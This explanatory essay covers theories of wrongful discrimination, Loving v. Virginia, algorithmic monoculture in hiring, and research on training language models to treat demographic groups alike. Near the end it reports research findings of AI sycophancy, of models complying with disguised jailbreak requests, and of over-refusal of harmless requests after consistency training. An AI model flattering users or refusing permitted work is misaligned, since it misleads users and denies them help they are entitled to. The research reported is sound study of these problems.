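### What makes discrimination wrong

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, in *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, argues that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans any of them. On her account, to demean someone is to treat them as having lower moral worth, from a position that gives the treatment some force. Whether an act demeans depends more on social context and history than on intent. Suppose a school principal assigns pupils to the left or right side of a hall by the first letter of their surname. If the principal instead seats Black pupils on the left and white pupils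 on the right, the seats are just as good, but the rule repeats the practice of segregation and the pupils will understand it that way.

The Times Higher Education review of the book, *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, questions this reliance on history. Suppose an admissions officer rejects David and Denise because their names begin with D. Hellman holds that this does not demean them, because the act is too isolated to have any social "traction". The reviewer objects that people readily invent new distinctions between groups, which can quickly become cruel, and that Hellman offers no way to hold them in check. She could reply that a new distinction begins to demean people as it spreads, but David and Denise still could not complain of being demeaned.

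Other philosophers consider people's standing in society as a whole. In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued that egalitarians should try to end oppression and let people live together as equals, rather than compensate everyone for bad luck. She imagined a State Equality Board that mails checks to untalented and unattractive people, with letters explaining why they qualify. Some theories of equality would approve of the payments, but the letters insult everyone who gets one. Iris Marion Young, in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), objected to treating justice as only a matter of who gets what. She thought oppression could result from well-meaning people following ordinary rules and habits, without any individual oppressor.

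The main rival view is that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. In *Private Discrimination*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defends a version that gives extra weight to people who are badly off and takes account of what people deserve. He later developed the harm-based view in a book, which Hellman (2014) called careful and provocative in the review *Born Free and Equal?*. On this view, whether closing the swimming pools was wrong depends on how much worse off it made people and who those people were.

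*Harmless discrimination* (2015) objects that discrimination can be wrong even when it harms nobody, and that harm does not fully explain why it is wrong. For example, a landlord might reject an applicant because she is Black, and she might then find a better and cheaper apartment. She is better off, but most people would think the landlord wronged her. A defender of the harm-based view can answer that we condemn the landlord's policy because it would harm most of the people it turned away, but that seems to leave out her own complaint.

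Legal scholars also disagree about whether the wrong of discrimination is comparative, meaning that it lies in failing to treat people as the equals of others, or independent, meaning that it lies in denying them something they are entitled to whatever anyone else receives. Hellman finds both conceptions in American constitutional law in *Defending Two Concepts of Discrimination*. Kenneth Simons defends the comparative one in *Discrimination Is a Comparative Injustice* (2016).

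An invariance requirement best fits the idea that discrimination means treating one person worse than another, because a tester checks the requirement by comparing two outputs. Even on the harm-based view, a tester needs more information than those outputs, since the same loan refusal hurts a family with no savings more than a rich one.

There may be no single correct account of what makes discrimination wrong. *Wrongful Discrimination* calls the prospects for one "bleak", because accounts based on harm, disrespect or unequal social relations each explain some standard cases but do less well with indirect discrimination, implicit bias and algorithms. In *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination*, Hellman (2020) describes the philosopher Sophia Moreau's view that discrimination can wrong people in several ways, by subordinating them, restricting freedoms they are entitled to or denying them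 basic goods. Hellman notes that these wrongs can be hard to separate. For instance, Indigenous communities that lack safe water are denied a basic good, but the fact that it is these communities that lack it also carries a meaning. If there are several wrongs, a specification could prevent one and miss another.

### A marriage law that punished both partners

In 1958 Mildred Jeter, who was Black, and Richard Loving, who was white, married in Washington, D.C., and went home to Virginia, where their marriage was a crime. A judge sentenced them to a year in jail, then suspended the sentence on condition that they leave the state and not return together for 25 years. Virginia was one of 16 states that banned interracial marriage when the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, which unanimously struck down the bans in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967).

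Virginia's defense was in effect an invariance claim. The state argued that its law did not discriminate because it punished the white and Black partners equally. The Court had accepted similar reasoning in 1883, when it upheld an Alabama law that punished adultery between a Black person and a white person more severely than adultery within one race.

The table shows how such a law treats four couples.

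| | White woman | Black woman |
|---|---|---|
| White man | Legal | Crime |
| Black man | Crime | Legal |

Let *f*(*r*, *s*) be the verdict on a marriage between a man of race *r* and a woman of race *s*, and let *r*′ and *s*′ be the other race in each case. If we switch every race label, the verdict never changes:

*f*(*r*′, *s*′) = *f*(*r*, *s*).

If we switch only one partner's race, the verdict always changes:

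*f*(*r*′, *s*) ≠ *f*(*r*, *s*).

Virginia relied on the first comparison. The National Constitution Center's summary of the case uses the second, under which a white man who married a Black woman committed a crime because she was Black. The employer's decisions in *Bostock* had the same pattern, and the result again depended on which change the judges considered. To pass the one-partner test, a law would have to treat all four couples the same.

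Virginia's statute was less even-handed than it appears in the table. It barred white people from marrying anyone who was not white, with an exception for people who had a little American Indian ancestry, apparently to count descendants of Pocahontas as white. It let a Black person marry an Asian person, however. If we switch the labels "white" and "Asian" throughout, that legal marriage becomes a crime, so once a third group is included, the statute fails even the test of switching every label. The Court did not rest its decision on this asymmetry. It held that the law would be unconstitutional even if Virginia had wanted to protect the "integrity" of all races equally.

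A supporter of invariance requirements can therefore say that the right one is the one-partner test, which the law fails. But some rules that seem harmless also fail it. Many American states used to let a man and a woman marry but not two men or two women. A mixed doubles tournament in tennis accepts the same pairs. Under both rules, switching one partner's sex changes whether the pair is accepted, but switching both partners' sexes does not. Yet the Supreme Court struck down the marriage laws in 2015, and hardly anyone thinks that mixed doubles demeans gay people. The two rules are identical as functions from pairs of people to "yes" or "no", but they differ in what the excluded pairs lose and in what the exclusion has long conveyed about them.

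Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion in *Loving* relied on facts of that kind. Because Virginia prohibited interracial marriages only when one partner was white, Warren concluded that the law was designed "to maintain White Supremacy". He also objected that the law took away the freedom to marry. That freedom is an independent entitlement in Hellman's sense. An invariance requirement can't express it, because a state that abolished marriage for everyone would treat all couples the same.

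### Calling an applicant articulate

Suppose a company uses a language model to summarize job interviews. Two applicants, one white and one Black, give equally good answers, and the model writes "She is highly articulate" about both. A tester who compares the summaries will find no difference. But calling a Black professional articulate can suggest surprise that she speaks well. In 2007 Joe Biden, then a senator, called Barack Obama "articulate and bright and clean", and had to explain himself after an outcry.

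On Hellman's account, the two sentences may be different acts, because one praises an applicant and the second may praise her as an exception to her group. But a manager who knew that the software used that second sentence for every good speaker might not read any surprise into it, so what one summary conveys can depend on what the others contain.

Testers' methods for comparing replies can hide this problem. Eloundou and colleagues had good reason not to show their judging model which user had received which reply, but a judge can't assess what a sentence conveys about a person without knowing whom it describes.

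The company could use equal wording and still show respect by having the model report what each applicant did, such as answering every question with a clear example from her last job. The new summaries would pass the same invariance test as the old ones, so the reason for preferring them must come from outside the test. Where no wording suits everyone, a model may need difference awareness instead.

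### The same rejection everywhere

An arbitrary rule that does little damage at one firm can do much more when every firm adopts it. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) imagine hiring software trained on records in which the few graduates of Williams College happened to be terrible employees. The software learns to reject anyone who went there. Creel and Hellman argue that if one employer uses it, the rejected applicants have no moral complaint about its arbitrariness, because employers don't owe applicants a selection process that serves the employer's own aims. But if most employers use it, the same people lose access to much of the job market, and exclusion on that scale needs a justification that an arbitrary rule can't provide.

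The software could meet standard fairness criteria, including ignoring race and sex, and still misjudge the same people every time. It is also consistent in one respect, because it gives an applicant the same answer whichever employer she applies to.

Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled two firms that can each use their own judgment or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under some conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet they would hire better people on average if neither used it, because two independent judgments contain more information than one shared judgment. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues considered the people affected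 rather than the quality of hiring, and predicted that systems with shared components would more often give the same person the same result.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on records from pymetrics, a company whose software recommends applicants based on how they play online games. The records cover about 3.4 million people who applied to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The software recommended 10 percent of people who applied to four positions for none of them, and the same happened to 4 percent of those who applied to ten. On average, it rejected 41.8 percent of applications. If it had rejected each application independently with that probability, the figures would have been about 3 percent and less than 0.02 percent. The paper's own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also significantly lower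 than the observed rates.

For comparison, they reanalyzed the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, where rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had designed those résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants vary in ability. Good judges working independently would also tend to reject the same weak applicants, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from sharing a vendor.

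The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But in a simulation where people applied to more positions, though not all of them, they had to apply to 25 to bring the risk of being rejected by every one below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

Using models from different companies may not help much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared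 with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been unsuited to the job.

How much the models agree also depends on how the firms use them. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that when Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose between two résumés, their errors agreed more than 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When the models could decline to choose, their errors agreed less often than they would by chance.

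Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, separated agreement about qualifications from agreement about demographic details. They gave ten models a vacancy and two invented candidates, and varied one candidate's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age. They counted this candidate as excluded if at least nine models chose them less than half the time. Base models, which had only learned to predict text, excluded 5.6 percent of candidates. Versions trained further to follow instructions and complete tasks excluded 17.3 percent, mainly because they agreed more about qualifications. They also excluded older candidates more often (20.1 percent) than younger ones (14.5 percent).

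An invariance requirement that made all ten models ignore names and graduation dates would remove the gap between older and younger candidates, because the profiles were otherwise the same. But most of the exclusion would remain. Ten models that passed every demographic test could all still reject roughly the same sixth of the candidates.

### Whether anyone loses a job

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture excludes more people in the sense that matters. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Even with a shared algorithm, a candidate rejected by one firm can still get a job at the next, because the people ranked above her have already taken jobs elsewhere. Suppose two firms take turns hiring one person each from three candidates, and all rankings are equally likely.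 A given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible cases with a shared ranking and in 12 of the 36 with separate rankings, which is one third either way.

Hedden and Raghavan also question whether a shared algorithm is more likely to exclude an entire group, such as a race. One algorithm is more likely to rank a group last than 90 separate algorithms are to all rank it last. But separate algorithms can leave people jobless without ranking them last. For example, someone whom every firm ranks second could get no offers if each firm has a different first choice. Bias in a shared algorithm may also be easier to find and remove.

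Kim and colleagues' simulations provide some support for this reply. With the number of jobs fixed, the people who were hired got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applicants who could send more applications. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job under a shared model, and about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

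This is a convincing reply to the claim that monoculture must increase unemployment, but less so to a complaint about social standing. An applicant whom a widely used model rates poorly depends on a judgment she can't escape by applying elsewhere, which *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes as a severe bottleneck in the structure of opportunity. If the same people are rejected every year, they may become an underclass even if the number of jobs never changes.

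Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm would change its rankings as people gained experience, and that separate algorithms might exclude the same people just as persistently. The pymetrics records can't resolve this disagreement because they show who was recommended but not who eventually found work.

### What a passed test leaves open

The marriage laws, the interview summaries and the hiring models all support the same argument against relying on invariance:

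1. To check an invariance requirement, a tester compares one system's outputs across different versions of a case.
2. Whether an output demeans or subordinates someone also depends on its social meaning, on history and on what other decision-makers do.
3. These facts can vary while the system's outputs stay the same.
4. A system can therefore satisfy the requirement and still do relational harm.

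Mixed doubles and the old marriage laws illustrate step 3 because they allow the same pairs but have different meanings. The earlier point was that an invariance requirement leaves several rules open until someone adds a goal. This argument goes further, since even a complete list of a system's outputs would not determine whether the system did this kind of harm.

This conclusion applies only to what passing a test proves. Many demeaning practices, such as a separate entrance for Black customers, fail the simplest invariance test. A company that removes such differences in treatment has removed some relational harm, even if it can't be sure none remains.

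### Adding meaning and history to the test

Someone who favors invariance requirements can reply that these facts belong in the test. Let *c* be the social context, and let *m*(*x*, *y*, *c*) be what the output *y* conveys about person *x* in that context. Instead of requiring identical outputs, we could require identical meanings:

*m*(*x*, *f*(*x*), *c*) = *m*(*x*′, *f*(*x*′), *c*).

If "articulate" conveys surprise about one applicant but not the other, the two summaries now fail the test. For hiring, a tester could treat all the firms as one system whose output is the full list of their decisions, and require that an applicant's chance of being rejected by every firm not depend on age. Bone and colleagues' comparison of exclusion rates is close to such a test.

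The reply works when the harm falls on one group more than another, but it doesn't cover every harm. Reducing the overall exclusion rate of 17.3 percent would take a limit on how many people are rejected by every model, which is a goal rather than an invariance. Sameness of meaning doesn't guarantee respect either, because a chatbot that insulted all its users in the same way would pass. Most people want a chatbot to demean nobody, and an inspector with the right facts about context could check each response for that individually.

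Critics of the reply also object that somebody has to make the moral judgment before writing the requirement. No data set contains the function *m*. Kohler-Hausmann describes discrimination as a thick ethical concept, meaning that, like "cruel", it both describes and evaluates an action. In her view, we can't first detect discrimination as a neutral fact and then decide whether it is wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest starting the debate about how to treat members of a social group with diagrams of what gives the group its meaning, instead of diagrams of causes and effects. Any formula for *m* would record the outcome of that debate.

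The objection is correct, but like Westen's, it applies to any requirement of equal treatment, and it doesn't make invariance requirements useless. Once a company has decided that its interview summaries should not call people articulate, software can check a million summaries, and outsiders can dispute the decision. Relational harms make such decisions harder to keep up to date, because words acquire new associations and an eccentric hiring rule can become an industry standard.

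With hiring models, the developer may also be unable to get the missing facts. An employer can examine its own software but usually can't find out which applicants its competitors' software rejects. Creel and Hellman propose a remedy that doesn't require this information. For each decision, the software chooses at random from a set of models that are about equally accurate. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified, and one model wrongly rejects only Juan while another wrongly rejects only Alice. If every firm uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If the software picks between the two models at random each time, both he and Alice will get some interviews. If none of the models' decisions depend on race, decisions made by choosing randomly among the models won't either.

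Randomization helps less if all the available models make the same mistakes, as the language models that Kim and colleagues studied often did. Bone and colleagues therefore want regulators to run standardized audits that measure how closely different firms' biases correlate.

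## Training language models to be invariant

An audit can reveal that a chatbot gives women and men different advice, but fixing the chatbot usually means training it again. The developer then has to turn the requirement into a number that training can raise or lower. This is easy for a classifier that outputs one score, because the developer can penalize any difference between its scores for two versions of an input. For free-form replies, the developer first needs a way to measure how much two replies differ in the respects that matter.

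### Learning from a reward model

Developers usually train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. People compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the replies they prefer. The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Most reward models assume that people's preference between two replies to a prompt *x* depends only on the difference between the replies' scores:

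P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)),

where *r* is the score and σ converts a difference into a probability, which is one half when the scores are equal. Adding 100 to the score of every reply to one prompt would leave all these probabilities unchanged. Scores for replies to different prompts therefore have no common scale. If a reply to a woman scores 8 and a reply to a man scores 9, we can't tell which of them got the better reply.

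Demir and colleagues used a common training method called GRPO, which avoids the problem by comparing scores only among replies to the same prompt. The model writes 16 replies to each prompt, and training favors the ones that score above the average of the 16. But training therefore never compares the replies to a woman with the replies to a man, so nothing discourages the two sets from growing more different.

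### Bias in the reward model

The two sets will diverge if the reward model favors different replies for different people. To test whether it does, Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model (Qwen3-4B-Base) on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never refer to a person. They had it write replies to the prompt pairs that should get the same answer, and kept the replies whose wording did not depend on race or gender. Skywork, a widely used reward model, then scored each reply under both prompts in its pair.

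Skywork scored the same reply higher under the white prompt in 69.0 percent of comparisons and under the male prompt in 73.8 percent.

Most of this bias does no harm in training. Replies written for white users scored 0.331 higher under the white prompt than under the Black one, and replies written for Black users also scored 0.153 higher under the white prompt. The average of the two, about 0.24, is a general preference for the white prompt. It raises the scores of all replies to the same prompt equally, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts their average. The rest is a bonus of about 0.09 that each reply gets under the prompt it was written for. For gender, this bonus is about 0.15. The bonus does affect training, because it rewards the model for tailoring its replies to the user's race or gender even when these are irrelevant. For example, a reward model might favor a warm tone for one group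 and a plain list for another.

### Four ways to link the two prompts

Demir and colleagues designed four training objectives that connect the prompts in a pair. Each keeps Skywork's scores as the main reward and either changes how training uses them or adds something to them.

*Response Matching* penalizes the model when its next-word probabilities differ between the two prompts. Because this objective compares wording, it also penalizes harmless differences, such as "she" in one response and "he" in the other.

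*Reward Symmetrization* averages two reward model scores for each reply. The first scores the reply under its own prompt. The second scores it under the prompt for the other group, after fixed rules swap the gender or race words in the reply. A reply that suits only one group therefore gets a lower reward. But a reply that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, which is still higher than the average for a reply that scores 5 both times.

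*Reward Expectation Matching* penalizes the squared difference between the average score of the replies to one prompt and the average score of the replies to the other. Each set of replies is scored under its own prompt, so the two averages lack a common scale.

*Transformed Reward Expectation Matching*, the most successful of the four, scores both sets of replies under the same prompt. Let *x* be a woman's prompt and *y* a reply to it, let *x*′ and *y*′ be the man's prompt and a reply to that, and let τ be the rules that swap gender words. Writing E for the average over replies, the penalty is

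½(E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − E[*r*(*x*, τ(*y*′))])² + ½(E[*r*(*x*′, *y*′)] − E[*r*(*x*′, τ(*y*))])².

Suppose replies to the woman score an average of 8 under her prompt, and replies to the man score an average of 9 under his. The prompts alone might explain the difference. Now suppose the man's replies, reworded to refer to a woman, average 6 under the woman's prompt. The prompt is now the same for both sets, so the gap between 8 and 6 must come from the replies. Training then shifts credit away from the replies that widen this gap.

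This objective counts two sets of replies as "the same" if they earn the same average score when written for the same person, so their content can still differ. If the reward model scores advice about savings accounts as highly as advice about index funds, the language model could give women advice about savings accounts and men advice about index funds without any penalty. Equally bad replies would also pass, so the objective needs the ordinary reward as well.

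### More helpful and less invariant

In the main experiment, Demir and colleagues trained only on pairs that should get the same reply. They trained each version for 1,000 steps on three quarters of the data and tested it on the rest, rotating which quarter they held out. They measured helpfulness by the reward model's scores on 725 prompts that involve no demographic information. To measure bias, they compared the model's yes-or-no answers to Tamkin and colleagues' hypothetical decisions, and had three other language models grade its free-form replies for substance, assumed ability, tone and unsolicited remarks about the user's group.

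Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more helpful, but it also produced the largest demographic gap in yes-or-no decisions and the lowest grades on all four criteria. The four new objectives made the model about as helpful as ordinary reinforcement learning did, with less bias, and Transformed Reward Expectation Matching got the best grades for free-form replies. But bias still grew under all four objectives, only more slowly. The model was most invariant before reinforcement learning, when it was also least helpful. Doubling the weight on the best objective narrowed the gap in decisions further but lowered the helpfulness score and the grades.

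Response Matching did well when the model chose an answer from a list but poorly when it wrote free text. When a white user and a Black user asked how to reach a long-term savings goal, the model gave both similar advice about budgets and automatic transfers. But the reply to the Black user also recommended Black-led institutions and mentors, and claimed that Black people who save regularly reach their goals 70 percent faster. The reply to the white user cited research supposedly showing that race makes no difference to savings.

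Small differences in the probability of each word can accumulate. Suppose the two replies have a 0.5 percent chance of diverging at each word. One-word answers will almost always match, but 300-word replies will match throughout only about 22 percent of the time (0.995³⁰⁰). Once one reply mentions a Black-owned bank, the words that follow will build on it.

A developer who relied on BBQ, a standard test made up of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, could have missed the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the bias measured by BBQ but made the free-form replies worse on every criterion.

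The grades for free-form replies are also weak evidence, because each judge model saw only one reply and had to imagine how it would have differed for the other group. The judges' agreement, corrected for chance, was only fair. But the yes-or-no decisions, which do not depend on these judges, also show bias growing under ordinary training. The experiment covered two races, two genders and one small model, and larger models may behave differently.

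### Training on cases that should differ

A chatbot trained only on pairs of prompts whose replies should match might learn to ignore sex even when someone asks about cancer screening. Demir and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that added pairs whose replies should differ and prompts that mention no group. They applied the new objectives only to the pairs whose replies should match and used the ordinary reward for everything else.

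On the pairs that should differ, reply quality fell under ordinary training but stayed near its starting level under the two new objectives, Reward Symmetrization and Transformed Reward Expectation Matching. Models trained with the new objectives were also as good as the ordinarily trained model at using relevant demographic information. This is encouraging because they seem to have learned where a person's group matters instead of ignoring it everywhere.

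Other measures were less favorable. On multiple-choice questions that call for treating groups differently, the model trained with Transformed Reward Expectation Matching answered fewer correctly than the ordinarily trained model. Its gap in yes-or-no decisions also grew as large as the ordinarily trained model's, so mixing the data removed one of the benefits seen in the first experiment.

### Correcting the reward model

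A developer could correct a biased reward model before using it to train the chatbot. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a penalty based on the theory of Veitch and colleagues. The researchers group training examples by an irrelevant feature, such as the length of the reply, and penalize the reward model if its scores are distributed differently across the groups. The penalty compares whole groups, so it does not require any individual pair of examples to have matching scores. The researchers acknowledge that matching distributions are necessary for counterfactual invariance but do not guarantee it.

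They tried two versions. The unconditional version compares all the examples at once and resembles demographic parity. The conditional version makes separate comparisons among the replies people preferred and among those they rejected, so it is closer to equalized odds.

To test for flattery, they built 1,727 examples in which the preferred reply usually began "Yes, you are right." They then trained chatbots with each reward model and sampled 50 replies to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 replies contained the phrase for 92.67 percent of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.64 percent and the conditional one to 19.78 percent. But in these prompts the user had suggested the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" was true. The experiment shows that the penalty can make a chatbot use a phrase less often, but provides much less evidence about whether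 the chatbot would stop agreeing with mistakes.

For discrimination, they trained on about 35,000 examples that mentioned demographic characteristics and tested the resulting model on Tamkin and colleagues' decisions. The table shows discrimination scores (lower is better) when only names and similar cues indicated the person's group.

| Reward model | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 |
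| Conditional penalty | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 |
| Unconditional penalty | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 |

The unconditional version halved the average score, but nearly two-thirds of that improvement came from age, and the score for race hardly changed. The conditional version made the score for gender worse. Age is also the characteristic most likely to be a legitimate consideration. One test question is whether a patient of a given age should get priority for a kidney transplant, and a doctor might reasonably take age into account. The penalty applies to every example that mentions the characteristic, whether its use is legitimate or prejudiced.

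These results also qualify the finding that ordinary training increases bias. In this experiment, ordinary training raised the average score from 0.007 before reinforcement learning to 0.018 when the prompt stated the person's group, but lowered it from 0.334 to 0.224 when the prompt only implied the group. Demir and colleagues reported decisions for stated groups, so the two studies agree where they overlap, but training may have the opposite effect when the group is only implied.

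The effect on usefulness varied unpredictably. In conversations, the penalty barely changed overall quality. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained models to tell whether reviews were positive, the conditional penalty raised average accuracy on restaurant reviews that mentioned the irrelevant concepts from 70 to 99 percent. On film reviews, the same penalty lowered it from 74 to 58 percent, while the unconditional version raised it to 88 percent, so a developer would have to try both.

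Correcting for one feature can also overshoot or make another worse. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that training with an ordinary reward model increased the average length of one model's replies from 1,323 to 1,538. A length penalty reduced the average to 1,194, below its level before training, and the replies used more exclamation marks. Editing only the parts of the reward model that responded to irrelevant features avoided both problems, but the replies still averaged 1,511.

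### Fairness constraints on preferences

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) uses another definition of sameness. It requires the reward model's confidence in ranking the reply people preferred above the one they rejected to be about equal across groups. During training, an automatic penalty grows for as long as the model violates this constraint.

One of their three constraints, called "counterfactual fairness", requires equal confidence across groups among people who share a permitted characteristic, such as age. Despite its name, it does not involve imagining a change to anyone's race or sex. It gives developers a limited way to handle cases that should differ, because a tutoring program could adapt to a pupil's age but not their gender. It would not help when gender itself is relevant.

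Using three small language models, they trained reward models on human preferences grouped by demographic characteristics, then had each reward model pick answers to BBQ's questions. Bias on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for the model that improved most, and from about 12 to 9 and about 11 to 8 for the other two. Accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points. They also prove that, under their assumptions, a chatbot trained with a fairer reward model will be at least about as fair as one trained with an ordinary reward model. But they did not train a chatbot with the reward models in their experiments, and Demir and colleagues' results are a reason not to infer too much from BBQ about free-form replies.

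The constraint also allows any preferences people express. Suppose raters like condescending replies to women and straightforward replies to men. A reward model that matched both preferences equally well would satisfy the constraint and train the chatbot to condescend to women.

### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

Developers can avoid reward models if they already have a prompt that the model answers well. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) record a model's answer to a plain question such as "What is 2 + 2?" They then add an irrelevant cue, such as a remark that the user likes a wrong answer, and train the model to give the same answer as before. They use the same method against jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play.

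They tried two ways to define sameness. In one, the model learns to write the same words as before. In the other, it learns to have nearly the same internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading the prompt) over the text that both prompts share. The table gives results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percent. They trained separate models for flattery (the first two columns) and jailbreaks (the last two).

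| Training | Resisted the user's wrong answer | General knowledge | Complied with disguised harmful requests | Answered harmless requests that looked harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 86.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| Same words | 89.2 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 73.1 |
| Same activations | 86.7 | 87.8 | 52.2 | 95.2 |

The gains against flattery were larger for weaker models. For example, the same-words method raised the share of wrong suggestions that Gemma 3 4B resisted from 62.1 to 74.0 percent, and the model's general knowledge did not decline.

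Invariance training can make a model treat cases alike when it should tell them apart. In the jailbreak experiments, the model learned to treat a disguised harmful request like the plain one, but it also began refusing about a quarter of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help, but they warn that their method could teach a model to ignore too much. In their flattery examples, the user gave no reason for the opinion, so the results don't show how the trained model would treat an opinion backed by evidence, like the nurse's about the dose.

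Using the model's own answers helps preserve its abilities. When the researchers instead trained Gemini on the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the plain questions, Gemini's general knowledge score fell from 90.3 to 66.4 percent. A developer who changes the rules for good answers can also generate new training data from the updated model. But the method also trains the model to repeat its bad answers, so someone has to check the answers to the plain prompts before training.

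The method is harder to apply to race or sex. Removing the user's opinion from a question gives a natural clean prompt, but if two prompts differ only in the user's sex, neither is a clean version of the other. A developer could delete the user's sex from both, but the model might then assume a sex, just as it may assume the politics of a user who hasn't mentioned any.

*Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization* (Nam and Demszky, 2026) measures how irrelevant social information affects seven models' ratings of classroom transcripts, and proposes a training method related to direct preference optimization to reduce the effect. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In this method, the preferred response is the model's own reasoning without the irrelevant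 social information, so the training aims to keep the reasoning the same as well as the rating. The transcripts also come with experts' scores, which help check accuracy, since a model could give every teacher the same wrong rating whatever their background.

This kind of training can make a model worse. When Irpan and colleagues used direct preference optimization to reduce flattery, the smallest model's score rose from 48.9 to 72.0 percent, but Gemini's fell from 86.0 to 73.0 percent.

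Training for invariance can also produce a model that satisfies the requirement by saying little. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained, for comparison with the paper's own method, to prefer any neutral reply over one that took a position. Up to 96 percent of its replies were neutral. Such a model won't flatter anyone, but it is useless to someone who wants to know whether they treated a friend badly. The paper calls the model's behavior "extremely undesirable".

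### Editing what the model represents

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) change the model's internal activations while it runs, without retraining it. They first record the activations for many texts about Black people and many about white people. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's activation space that tracks race. They find a direction for gender in the same way.

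Let **v** be the model's activations at some point, **u** the direction for race with length 1, and *b* the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. The edit replaces **v** with

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**,

where **v** · **u** measures how far **v** lies along the direction. Every text then has the same value, *b*, on the race direction. The researchers make this change at every layer of the model and for every word. "The same" therefore applies to one part of the model's internal state, and they have to test separately whether its decisions match as well.

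They tested the edit on real résumés with the names changed. Instructions to avoid bias worked well in simple prompts. But when they added details such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the cause. In 63 cases where changing the demographic signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

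The edit requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers applied it to four open models. It reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts. This is an advantage over removing names, which leaves such clues in place. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 points (Mistral Small 24B) and 3.7 points (Gemma 3 12B).

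The edit could do more damage outside hiring. A medical chatbot that could no longer distinguish a woman from a man along the gender direction might give worse advice about cancer screening. Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on decisions where race and gender should make no difference, and they note that it may not erase everything a model represents about either. Because the edit leaves the model's weights unchanged, a company could switch it on for screening résumés and off for medical questions. This works if the company knows in advance what each system is for, but a general chatbot may get both kinds of request in one conversation.
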